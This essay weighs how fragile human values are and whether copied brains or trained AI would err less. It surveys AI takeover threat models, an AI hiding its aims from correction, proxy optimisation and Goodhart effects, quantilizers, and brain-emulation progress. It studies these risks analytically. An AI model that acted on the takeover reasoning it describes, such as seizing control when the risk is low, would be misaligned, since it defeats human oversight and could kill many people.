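A target is tolerant if people can get nearly everything they want from modest resources. One forum commenter estimates that the Milky Way has enough stars to give everyone now alive a solar system, yet contains less than a billionth of the stars that people could eventually reach. A machine that cared only slightly about humans might leave them the galaxy and turn everything else into paperclips. This could delight someone who mainly wants living people and their families to flourish, but someone who wants as many happy lives as possible would lose almost everything they wanted.

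Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks something like this is reasonably likely after a takeover by misaligned AI. The AIs might give a little weight to what living humans want, and so spare them. He still expects such a takeover to eliminate much of the future's long-run value. A little concern for humans would also protect them less during the takeover than after it, and he warns that the takeover could kill hundreds of millions of people, or even billions, if killing them made it easier.

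It would also help if the AI system's values were easy to satisfy. In a 2024 essay on value fragility and AI takeover, Carlsmith imagines an AI system that gets 99% of everything it could want from a small amount of resources and needs the galaxies only for the last 1%. It would have little reason to risk a fight it might lose. But if it could take over with almost no effort or risk, the last 1% might be reason enough. The same is true of an AI system with nearly human values that would find a human-run world 99% as good as its own. So even if roughly right values make for a good future, they don't guarantee that people will stay in charge of it.

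Carlsmith adds that fragility can make conflict more likely when a takeover is difficult. If values are fragile in both directions, the machine stands to lose as much from a future that humans optimise as humans do from one that the machine optimises. Both would have less at stake if values were less fragile. People could lower the stakes further by credibly promising to share power and leave the machine some of what it wants.

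### Agents that do not optimise hard

Carlsmith suspects that the usual example, a paperclip maximiser, makes fragility seem more obvious than it is. Paperclips are nothing like human values, so even a half-hearted paperclip maker produces little that people care about. He suggests thinking instead of an AI system trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, but left with slightly distorted versions of those ideas. On most everyday tasks it would act much as its makers intended. It would act very differently only if it looked for the most "helpful" arrangement of the whole world.

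More errors in a powerful agent's values become tolerable if it searches less widely, or stops at a good result instead of seeking the best one. Researchers have proposed formal versions of this restraint, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the better actions. Human motives work a bit like this. A mother who wants the best for her son does not usually reorganise the city around him, partly because she cannot, but also because she cares about other things and follows rules such as not stealing.

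A defender of the fragility thesis would answer that the mother's restraint comes mostly from weakness, and that a very powerful agent will optimise hard for whatever it wants. Carlsmith objects that this answer assumes the agent acts to maximise a single score, cares only about outcomes, and always has a use for more resources, and that advanced minds need not have any of these features. An agent with many motives, some of them about its own conduct, might never push any one of them to its extreme.

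This seems right about what is possible, but a restrained mind would also have to stay restrained. It might lose to less restrained minds, or build a successor that optimised harder. Carlsmith also asks whether people would want restraint even from a mind with exactly their own values, since by those values a less optimised world is just a worse one. His partial answer is that people are unsure what is best, which gives them a reason to avoid extremes, though they might give up that caution once they felt sure.

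### Sharing power

People often feel that errors would matter less if many agents held power, since no single mistaken set of values could then take over everything. Carlsmith tests this feeling with a case in which you have no power and none of the agents who do have it shares your values. He cannot find a good reason to expect that you would like the result.

Carlsmith considers several reasons why having many agents might help. With more agents, one of them is more likely to hold your values, but if values are fragile it would have to hold them almost exactly, and that is still unlikely. Rivals might stop one another from getting more than, say, 90% of what they want, so that none reaches the extremes. But an agent with fewer options can still pick the most extreme of those it has. Agents that can make binding agreements might even act as one agent with a blended set of goals, which would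 bring back the original problem. Carlsmith thinks the way different agents interact, as people do in a lively city, may be valuable, but he says nobody has explained why this would make the future better for someone whose values none of the agents hold.

Grace considers an easier case, in which people keep some of the power. The world already contains many people, companies and political movements whose aims don't match those of humanity as a whole, and laws and social pressure keep most of them from doing too much harm. She thinks that if AI gradually becomes a large part of this world, the outcome depends on how fast people correct its errors compared with how fast its influence grows. To give an invented example, if AI's share of important decisions doubled every year, people would have to halve the remaining error every year to stop the combined effect from growing.

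Grace did not think it obvious that people would lose this race. One commenter objected that today's checks work because even the most powerful actors are fairly weak. No government has eliminated dissent. An actor stronger than everyone else put together would be in a very different position, even if it got there by small steps that each looked worthwhile. If the AI system hid its aims, correcting it would also be much harder, and nobody would have grounds to call its errors small. Shared power is therefore a good source of tolerance while people hold a real share of it, but a doubtful one once they lose that share.

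### Better by some factor

Greenblatt holds that human control would be better than AI control by some finite factor, a position between the view that AI control would be worthless and the view that it would be fine. He expects thoughtful humans to converge substantially on something like his own values. He expects less convergence between himself and AI systems, because training might leave them with messy and oddly specific desires. In a forum comment he put human control at "perhaps 4x better" than AI control, and guessed that control by him personally would be about three times better than human control. He also disagreed with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view of how fragile value is. In another exchange he estimated that AI systems that took over would achieve 10–30% of the value of human control, and that aliens would achieve 50–90%.

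These are guesses, as Greenblatt acknowledged. But people would make quite different decisions if emulations were four times better than a designed mind rather than infinitely better. Suppose people could either trust a designed mind now or wait, with only a 20% chance of getting emulations before something else ruined the future. They should wait if emulations were infinitely better. But at four times better, waiting would be worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 times as much as trusting the designed mind, so they should not wait.

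The factor also depends on which humans are in control. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* compares AI with a single person who seizes power. People willing to do that are more likely than others to be callous or manipulative, and they might be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely in AI. Today's AI systems seem kind, humble and cooperative. The essay tentatively concludes that an AI takeover would be less bad. Its point about would-be dictators is good, and applies equally to emulations of them. The behaviour of today's systems is weaker evidence, because if an AI had seized power against its makers' wishes, its training had probably not gone to plan.

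### Three standards of success

How accurate an AI system's values must be depends on the outcome people want. They might want only to avoid disaster, so that humanity survives without terrible suffering. They might want a good future, which nearly everyone living in it would call wonderful. Or they might want a future nearly as good as any they could have achieved. Grace had the second of these in mind. She thought that if an AI system's values were slightly wrong, we might still recognise what it built as a "wondrous utopia", though not the best that people could have designed after thousands of years of thought.

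Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, sets out the opposing case for the highest standard. It gives extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future, roughly the best one in ten thousand, a value of 1. A future is "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5 and "near-best" if it scores above 0.9. A future scores below 0.5 if an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction would be better than getting that future for certain.

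Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion happy people, who are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, on an Earth without war or environmental ruin. This is clearly a good future, but it could still have a serious flaw that its inhabitants never noticed. They might own digital minds as property and treat them much worse than they should. They might live in one solar system when they could have filled galaxies with flourishing lives. Or they might have the wrong idea of wellbeing and fill the world with blissful beings who know nothing and love nobody. Such mistakes were normal for most of recorded history, when people lived with slavery or the subjugation of women and often neither the perpetrators nor the victims saw anything wrong.

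### Value as a product of many factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill propose that the value of the future may be a product of many fairly independent factors, such as freedom, happiness and diversity. If any factor is zero, the whole product is zero, and small errors in several factors can compound into a large loss. The table compares the product of ten factors with their average.

| Scores on ten factors | Average | Product |
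|---|---|---|
| All ten at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| All ten at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| All ten at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

If value depends on ten factors, one mind might get each factor 90% right, while another gets nine exactly right and lacks the tenth completely. The two do equally well if value is the average of the factors, but if it is their product, the first loses about two thirds of the value and the second loses all of it.

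Moorhouse and MacAskill also calculate what happens if each factor takes a random value between 0 and 1. With N factors, the expected product is 2⁻ᴺ, which is about 0.03 for five factors. In the five-factor case, a future better than three quarters of the others scores only 0.034. The best future in a thousand scores about 0.48, and only about 1.5% of futures reach half of that. But nobody who builds a mind or a society picks its qualities at random, so this calculation shows how rare great futures would be without any effort to reach them. The factors may also depend on one another, since free people who disagree about how to live will probably produce some diversity without planning it.

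Grace's distinction between missing and distorted parts still holds in the product model. A mind with ten small distortions leaves a third of the value, which is much better than a world of paperclips.

### Why most moral views might be hard to satisfy

The product model is only an illustration, so Moorhouse and MacAskill also go through the main ways of valuing a future. They find that very few are "easygoing", meaning that a wide range of futures would count as mostly great.

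On some views, value grows in proportion to resources. The reachable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Settling the other galaxies would not be enough either. If the best uses of matter and energy are much better than the rest, as the best experiences seem to be much better than ordinary ones, achieving most of the possible value would require using most of those resources for almost exactly the right thing.

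Other views put a ceiling on value, so that a modest civilisation can come close to it. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, including any distant aliens, humanity's contribution is so small that value again grows roughly in proportion to resources. If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, much depends on how good and bad things add up. If they have separate ceilings, and a utopia around one star gets halfway to the ceiling for good things, then one star system of equally intense misery gets halfway to the ceiling for bad things. A civilisation of 10²² stars with one such miserable system and the rest perfect would score at most about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, where 1 is the ceiling for good things.

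The remaining option is to subtract the bad from the good first and then apply the ceiling. This view is easygoing, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it has absurd results. If a future contained a million galaxies of misery and just enough happiness to cancel it out, adding one small utopia would move that future from no better than extinction to mostly great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue by ruling out alternatives, but every view they consider has consequences that are hard to accept. One implies, strangely, that a single miserable star among 10²² would cancel half the value of the rest. Someone who thinks value is proportional to resources would have to prefer a 0.001% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this can seem fanatical. Anyone who would refuse that gamble has some evidence that their own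 values are more easygoing than the argument allows, even if they can't express those values in a tidy formula.

Being unsure which view is right doesn't remove the difficulty. In one of the essay's examples, someone divides their confidence equally among three views, on which the common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, 0.8 and 0.0001. The average is about 0.53, so the utopia narrowly counts as mostly great. But this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the more plausible ways of comparing the views give extra weight to the one on which the utopia is worth almost nothing.

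### What a rough match could secure

A mind with roughly the right values has a fair chance of avoiding disaster if those values include real concern for the people who already exist. It could also secure a good future if it has distorted some human values but isn't missing any, and if it either doesn't push its values to extremes or leaves people able to correct it. These conditions don't require a perfect match with human values, but somebody would have to check that they held.

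If the value of a future is anything like a product of several factors, a roughly right set of values probably cannot secure a nearly best future. With ten factors, a future needs to score about 0.93 on each to be mostly great and about 0.99 on each to be near-best. Few humans would meet that standard as judged by other humans, and this counts against emulations as well. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, who also works at Redwood Research, discuss how good the future would be if humans kept control, stayed sane and remained about as democratic as France is now. Greenblatt guesses that they would achieve 10–20% of the possible value, on a scale where a paperclip maximiser scores zero. He expects most of the loss to come from people not thinking very hard about what to do with the universe, and some from lasting disagreement. Shlegeris says he no longer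 assumes that the future would be very good if AI did not kill everyone.

The choice of standard can change which risks seem worth taking. Greenblatt compares two options. The first carries a 5% risk of AI takeover and, if takeover is avoided, leads to a future worth 10% of the maximum. The second carries an 80% risk but otherwise leads to a future worth 50%. The expected values are 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so someone who cared only about expected value would narrowly prefer the second. Greenblatt calls this a messed-up trade, and most people would surely refuse it, since they would be happy with a merely good future.

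## How much a small error in values costs: the formal results

Suppose an agent has ten units of resources to divide between two goods, a and b, and the true value of the result is √(ab). The best split is five units of each, which scores 5. An agent whose values omit b puts all ten units into a and scores 0. An agent that values both goods but weights them 60 to 40 maximizes a^0.6 × b^0.4. It chooses six units of a and four of b and scores 4.90, only 2% below the best score.

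If the true value is instead √a + √b, the agent that omits b does much better. It still spends everything on a, but it gets 71% of the best possible score, because a is now worth having without b.

| Split chosen | Score if value is √(ab) | Score if value is √a + √b |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| 6 and 4 | 4.90 | 4.45 |
| 10 and 0 | 0 | 3.16 |

So the loss from an error depends on the kind of error and the shape of the true values. The first formula works like the product model of value, in which a single factor of zero makes the total value zero.

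An error can also be ruinous when the agent values every good and its weights are nearly right. A third agent weights the goods 51 to 49 but ignores diminishing returns, so it maximises 0.51a + 0.49b. Each unit of a adds slightly more to this sum than a unit of b, so the agent buys only a. If the true value is √(ab), the result is worth 0, the same as for the agent that omitted b.

### Leaving something out

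*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who wants more of several attributes of the world. She can change the world only through a robot, and the goal she gives it covers only some of those attributes. Resources are limited, so past a certain point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum level.

They first prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal, and get a higher score, so it would not have settled yet.

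Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers tell the system to pursue only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. True value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The best state has 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. If no attribute can drop below zero, the system ends up with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or wellbeing, yet the total is about 14.1, only 29% below the maximum.

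Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two more conditions for the loss to be unlimited. The first is that, for any level of value, the states that are at least that good and that the resources allow form a compact set, meaning one that includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Going far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad. The second is that the minimum possible value of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the first condition holds, then for any outcome, however bad, some minimum is low enough that the robot ends up with an outcome at least as bad. This is true for every goal that leaves out an attribute and every method of pursuing it.

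An agent that ignores variety could do far less damage than one that ignores suffering, because variety cannot fall below zero, while suffering can keep increasing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The robot could leave every unmentioned attribute as it is, so that any progress towards its goal would be a real improvement, but it would then have to avoid affecting a long list of things nobody has told it about. Alternatively, the person could keep updating the goal before the robot goes too far, each time naming the attributes that currently matter most to her relative to the resources they require. This works only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for her to react, and lets her change its goal. If it might wreck an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain, her only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

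The remedies work better together. If she names only the most and least important attributes at each step, and the robot holds all the others fixed, the world in their model eventually reaches the best possible state.

### Neth's criticism

The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that this model covers only what he calls subset proxies, which leave out some of the attributes people care about. A proxy can include every attribute and still be wrong, for instance by giving them equal weight when some matter more than others. Grace expected machine learning to distort values, not delete them. If she is right, a theorem about deleted values may not apply to trained minds.

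Neth also thinks compactness is the wrong condition. In his example, people care about happiness, x, and beauty, y. The true value is x + y, neither can be negative, and resources limit them so that 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. A robot that pursues only happiness ends up with about 4.25 of it and no beauty. If the world started with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to about 4.25, but if it started with 2 of each, the total rises slightly. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain why only one of them goes badly. The condition also rules out any values that set a limit on how bad things can get. For example, √(ab) fails the condition because it never goes below zero, even though leaving out b reduces the value to zero.

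He proposes a condition he calls Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that every possible world with that attribute at its floor would be worse than today's. If the condition holds, a robot that pursues its goal to the end leaves the world worse than it is today. The condition needs only a ranking of worlds from better to worse, not an exact measure of value.

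This seems a better account of when omission does harm, but the conclusion now depends mostly on the condition. Anyone who accepts the condition has already agreed that some omitted part of human values is too important to lose, which is close to what defenders of the fragility thesis need to show. "Worse than today" is also a much weaker conclusion than "worthless". And the result covers only the state the robot finally reaches, not how soon things start to go wrong.

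Neth also doubts the remedies. To keep updating the goal correctly, the person would need to know how much every attribute matters at every step, and if she could measure that, she would hardly need a proxy. He is more hopeful about a cruder rule of stopping the robot when things start getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. But the damage may show up late, or people may not be able to tell whether the robot caused it.

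### Passing a test with catastrophic values

Cross and colleagues ask whether an agent could ruin the world even after engineers had closely checked its values. In their model, people and the agent each score every possible state of the world. An optimiser begins with some probability on every state and, as its power grows, moves probability towards the states the agent scores highest. They call the agent's values catastrophic if expected human value falls to its lowest possible level as power grows without limit, whatever the starting probabilities and optimiser. They also define partial catastrophe, in which human value ends up at or below some chosen level.

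They illustrate this with a railway junction where two trains are approaching and the agent controls two switches. Unnecessary turns slow the trains down, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Setting of the switches | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

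The agent agrees with people about three of the four states, and its power determines how much the fourth matters. One standard optimiser multiplies the starting probability of each state by eᵏᵍ, where g is the agent's score and k is its power, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If all four states start out equally likely, expected human value is 0.5 at k = 0. At k = 10, the crash has a probability of 70% and expected human value is 0.26. At k = 50, expected human value is below 0.01.

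Suppose the engineers can guarantee only that the agent disagrees with people about at most a certain fraction of states. If people consider no state perfect, a guarantee that allows even one error also allows catastrophic values, because the agent could give the worst state a perfect score and prefer it to all others. With 1,000 states, disagreement about 0.1% of them is enough. If the states are the settings of twenty on/off switches, there are more than a million of them, so the engineers would have to rule out even an error rate of about one in a million.

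People can tolerate more error if they consider some states perfect. Even if the agent wrongly gives the worst state a perfect score, it would be just as content with any state it correctly scores as perfect, so its values are catastrophic only if it also marks down every perfect state. If 99 of the 1,000 states are perfect, this takes 100 errors, and the threshold rises to 10%. This version assumes that people give at least three different scores. The result supports the view that an agent's values can differ somewhat from human values without being catastrophic.

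But an agent below the threshold is not necessarily safe. With 99 perfect states, an agent whose only error was to give the worst state a perfect score would rate 100 states equally good. If it chose among them at random, it would have a 1% chance of picking the worst. Cross and colleagues don't count its values as catastrophic, because the definition requires every optimiser to end in disaster.

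They also consider a world whose states vary continuously, like the positions of atoms in a box. Here no test of this kind is strict enough. The engineers might guarantee that the agent's score for a randomly drawn state will be within 0.01 of the human score 99.9999% of the time, and catastrophic values could still pass. To construct such values, Cross and colleagues start with human values and trim the scale slightly, so that no state scores quite 1. They then add a thin spike that rises to 1 at the state people consider worst. (They also add a dip to 0 elsewhere, to keep the scores on the same scale.)

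The spike can be arbitrarily thin. If it covered a billionth of the possible states, a million random checks would miss it 99.9% of the time. A sufficiently powerful agent would still aim for it, because its tip has the highest score. In practice, an agent would have to find the spike first, and the scores elsewhere would give no clue to its location. The theorem avoids this difficulty by letting the agent's power grow without limit.

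### Caring about everything in the wrong proportions

The third result of Cross and colleagues goes beyond subset proxies to an agent that wants more of everything people want more of, but may trade one thing for another at different rates than people would. Such an agent ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. Its trade-offs determine which point it chooses, and for every point on the frontier, some agent of this kind likes that point best. So an agent that cares about all the right things could still choose a point that people would find terrible, if the frontier contains one.

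In one example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. Its budget is fixed, so it can buy better ingredients only by serving fewer meals. An agent that weighs the two goals wrongly might serve as many meals as it can and sacrifice satisfaction completely, even though it cares about satisfaction.

The same is true of the two goods, where the frontier consists of every way of spending all ten units. If value is √(ab), the two ends are the worst points on the frontier and score 0, and the agent with weights of 51 to 49 chooses one of them. If value is √a + √b, the ends score 71% of the maximum, so no agent that wants more of both goods can do worse than that. How much people could lose from mistaken trade-offs therefore depends on how bad the worst efficient world would be. One efficient world might have no freedom in exchange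 for a little extra happiness, and many people would hate it.

This weakens Grace's reply that a distorted value does much less harm than a missing one. The distortion was harmless in the agent that chose six and four because that agent still valued each good more when it was scarce. The agent with weights of 51 to 49 was closer to the right weights but didn't value scarce goods more. A catastrophe that brings human value to its lowest possible level is harder to produce, because it requires an unusually shaped set of possible worlds, which Cross and colleagues call "not terribly natural".

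### Possible errors and likely errors

Cross and colleagues prove that some catastrophic values could pass a strict test, but not that training is likely to produce them. The railway agent shares human preferences about everything except a crash, which it considers perfect, and it's hard to see how anyone would train an agent like that by accident. The spike is even stranger. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect most natural values that pass a strict test to be close to human ones. The theorem about omissions, by contrast, applies to every goal that leaves something out. It remains uncertain whether real agents' goals do leave something out, and whether the theorem's conditions about floors and compactness hold.

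Estimating how likely a catastrophic error is requires knowing how likely training is to produce each possible set of values. Cross and colleagues suggest starting from the evidence that machine learning favours simple functions. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and by choosing the language, one can make any particular function as probable or improbable as one likes. Getting an actual probability would require working out which language a real training process corresponds to.

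The pattern of errors matters as much as their number. Imagine a million plans with true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent scores nearly all of them correctly but gives one plan in a thousand an undeserved bonus of 1. A weak agent that considers ten plans at random will probably meet no faulty ones, and will get about 0.9. A strong agent that considers all million will certainly choose a faulty one, but the result depends on which plans are faulty:

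- If the bonuses fall on plans at random, the agent picks the best of the thousand faulty plans, whose true value is about 0.999, and the errors do no harm.
- If the bonuses fall at random but vary enormously in size, it picks the plan with the largest bonus, whose true value is on average 0.5. It might as well have chosen blindly.
- If the bonuses fall only on plans worth less than 0.1, it gets less than 0.1, and its strength has made things much worse.

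Researchers have proved more general results. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the effect of optimizing hard for a proxy depends critically on how common very large errors are. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. The effect also depends on how the errors relate to the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a case in which large errors tend to occur where true value is low, and optimizing for the proxy drives true value towards zero.

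In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a very capable agent with a fixed goal that scores only outcomes. They calculate a lower bound on how much information about human preferences the goal must contain if the agent is to avoid catastrophe. The bound is a factor reflecting how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome, divided by the chance that a given outcome is attainable. Attainability matters because whoever sets the goal doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so they have to supply fallbacks. If each safe outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, they need about a million of them.

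Whether this amount is prohibitive depends on the numbers. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1, anything below 0.5 is a catastrophe, and an agent with an arbitrary goal would achieve about 0.001. The first factor is then about 4 bits. With a one-in-a-million chance of attaining each outcome, the bound is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, roughly the text of a novel. Today's language models learn from far more text than that. Marklund and colleagues, however, suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

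They also assume that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, or, in a second version, nothing about outcomes outside its own group. Human values are more regular than this. Someone who learns that people hate being deceived by friends can guess how people would feel about being deceived by a government. The bound therefore probably overstates what designers would have to supply, though it is hard to say by how much.

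The bound also suggests a way to compare copied and designed minds. A brain scan and a large collection of human writing would both contain an enormous amount of information about values, but only what ends up in the agent's goal counts towards the bound.

### Quantilizers

Nearly all of these disasters occur when an agent pursues its goal as hard as possible. Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a goal that contains very little information about human preferences can improve on no information at all, if the goal is well chosen and the optimisation pressure is low enough.

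Quantilizers are one way of limiting the pressure. Jessica Taylor proposed them while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. The designers begin with a baseline, a list of possible actions with a probability for each, such as how likely a person would be to take it. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks the actions by its own values, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a tenth of the baseline probability, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its baseline probability. A 0.01-quantilizer keeps only the top hundredth and so optimises harder. An agent that kept the whole list would imitate the baseline.

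A 0.1-quantilizer never makes an action more than ten times as likely as it was in the baseline. Its expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the baseline, however wrong its values are. The limit for a 0.01-quantilizer is a hundred times. Suppose an action that leads to the tip of the spike has a baseline probability of one in a billion. A maximiser that knew about the action would certainly take it, whereas a 0.01-quantilizer would take it with a probability of at most one in ten million, however highly the action scored. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it.

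The protection depends on how rarely the baseline includes harmful actions. If people take some harmful action 5% of the time and the agent rates it highly, a 0.1-quantilizer may take it half the time. Risks also add up over repeated decisions. A 0.01-quantilizer could raise an action's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, and over a thousand independent decisions the chance of taking it at least once would be nearly 10%. MIRI mentions repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers do badly. *Embedded Agency* adds that nobody has a good way to estimate the likely error or to decide how much risk is acceptable.

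A quantilizer is also less useful than a perfect maximiser with the right values, since it usually passes up the best action. MIRI describes a quantilizer with a human baseline as "a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer". Such an agent gets some of its good behaviour from human values that nobody has written down. An emulation could supply the baseline, but so could a model trained to predict what people do, if its predictions were good enough.

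### What would decide between copying and training

These theorems apply equally to an imperfect emulation, because none of them depends on where an error came from. An unrecorded receptor could leave the emulation with a missing value, and fear that was slightly too strong relative to kindness would give it a mistaken trade-off. If it had enough power and pursued its values hard enough, it would do as much damage as a designed mind with the same error.

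Most of these theorems apply only to minds that maximise something. A defender of emulation could answer that people don't, so a copy of a person wouldn't either. That may be true, but those theorems also wouldn't apply to a designed mind that didn't maximise anything, and engineers might build one deliberately, as Taylor proposed.

Anyone who prefers emulations therefore has to show that copying a brain tends to produce less harmful errors than training does. The two-goods example shows that either method could easily come out ahead. Suppose true value is √(ab), and copying has a 5% chance of losing one of the goods entirely but otherwise gets everything right. It then achieves 95% of the possible value on average. If training always produces the agent that chooses six and four, it achieves 98%, so training is better. But if training also has a 10% chance of producing an agent that ignores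 diminishing returns, its average falls to 88%, and copying is better. These error rates are invented, and no one has measured the real ones.

A theorem could settle the matter if it started from the errors each method tends to produce and showed that one method's expected loss stays small at levels of optimisation pressure where the other's becomes large. This would be difficult to prove because nobody has a good mathematical description of either kind of error.

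Experiments might answer this sooner. Researchers could invent a set of values they know exactly, train many agents on limited feedback about them, and let each agent search harder and harder for the outcome it prefers. They would record how much true value remained at each level of search, and whether the losses came from missing values, mistaken trade-offs or something like a spike. To imitate brain copying, they could copy an agent that already had the right values, introduce the sorts of error a scan might make, such as weakening every connection of one type, and then run the same search with the copies.

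If the copies kept most of the value at levels of pressure where the trained agents lost it, that would be evidence for preferring emulations. If the trained agents did as well or better, it would be hard to justify preferring emulations on the grounds that values are fragile. Either result would be indirect evidence, because an artificial network may not fail in the way a brain does. Researchers can already look for errors in trained models, but they can only guess at the errors that copying would produce until somebody emulates at least an animal brain in detail.

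## How human values fare when a brain or its circumstances change

Nobody can yet emulate a person and check years later whether their values have changed, so the evidence on copying and drift is indirect. It comes from models of animal brains, people with brain injuries or diseases, and surveys that measure the same adults' values years apart.

### What brain models can reproduce

Complete maps of a brain's neurons and their connections, known as connectomes, exist only for small animals. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. One model joins 136 of them to a simulated body and reproduces the zigzag path a worm takes towards an attractive chemical. Modellers have also reproduced how young zebrafish, which have about 100,000 neurons, swim to hold their place when their surroundings seem to move. Models of the mouse brain cover only parts of it. One model has as many neurons as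 a human brain, but its builders estimated the wiring from scans that divide the brain into three-millimetre cubes.

The clearest check on behaviour so far comes from a model of the adult fruit fly's brain. Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled over 127,400 neurons and about 50 million connections from a fly's connectome. They gave every neuron the same simple electrical behaviour and adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a connection. They then stimulated the model's taste neurons and the neurons that sense antennal movement, and compared the results with experiments on real flies. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, 91% of the model's 164 predictions were correct. This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, although most of the tests involved feeding and grooming, whose circuits scientists already understood well.

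In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a fly brain model to a simulated body, and many people took the video to show an uploaded fly. Eon's own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the fly as a work in progress. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that the virtual fly walks and grooms but cannot form a memory, because nothing in the model lets its connections change. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, other researchers showed that a network based on a worm's connectome could also drive a virtual fly's body, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. A fly that walks convincingly is therefore weak evidence that its brain model is right, because the software linking brain to body may be producing much of the movement.

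More demonstrations followed in September, when enthusiasts used a new map of a male fly's nervous system to make virtual flies play video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault checked the ones whose code he could find. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), he writes that most lack a full loop from sensation to movement, and that nobody has uploaded a fly. The Allen Institute, a research organisation, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of flies and zebrafish in three to eight years, and of humans in a few decades.

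### Why measurement is the bottleneck

Modellers of small brains mainly lack data rather than computing power, since a single modern graphics chip can run a fly-sized model. Nobody has recorded every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm. One team trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict their brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. Predicting about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

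Several models can also fit the same recordings of neural activity equally well, because different combinations of connection strengths and cell properties may produce the same output. This problem is called parameter degeneracy. Two models could therefore match every existing measurement but make different predictions about an untested situation. Zanichelli and colleagues want more experiments in which researchers switch particular neurons on or off and record how others respond, since these can distinguish between models that passive recording cannot.

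A review led by Ruohan Zhang proposes judging brain models by how detailed, complete and up to date the measurements behind them are, not by how many neurons they contain. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* explains that the review is about "digital twins", models of one living person that researchers keep correcting against that person's brain. An emulation made by slicing up a preserved brain could not be corrected this way, because the original would no longer be there to measure.

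Scientists writing in MedBound Times say that most existing models of individual human brains perform barely better than they would with a random stranger's wiring diagram. These models are much coarser than an emulation would be. But Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion requires an emulation to resemble its original more than it resembles anyone else, and most current models barely meet it even for broad patterns of activity.

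### Whether present tests would notice a lost value

Tests of brain models probably would not reveal errors in a small group of neurons essential to a motive. In one of the most advanced tests, a model receives ten seconds of a young zebrafish's brain activity and predicts the next thirty. The score is the average error over more than 70,000 neurons. If a hundred neurons were essential to some motive and the model got all of them wrong, their errors would carry only one seven-hundredth of the weight in that average.

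Behavioural tests could work better, but only if the testers thought to look for the missing motive. Some researchers have proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which a virtual animal has to behave just like a real one in unfamiliar surroundings. A virtual beaver, for instance, would have to build dams. Zanichelli and colleagues describe this as more of a concept than a finished benchmark, and they exclude the preservation of personality from the scope of their own work.

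The fly model's 91% is also weak evidence about motives. Shiu and colleagues treated neurons that release dopamine as ordinary neurons that excite their neighbours. In a living brain, dopamine is also a neuromodulator, a chemical that changes how whole circuits respond. Most models leave out these effects, even though a change in dopamine signalling can alter what a person wants.

### Injuries that change conduct more than intelligence

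Neurologists know of several conditions in which brain damage changes what people care about but leaves them clever. Such conditions should be rare if the all-or-nothing claim is right that a flawed copy of a human mind would usually lose its abilities along with its motives.

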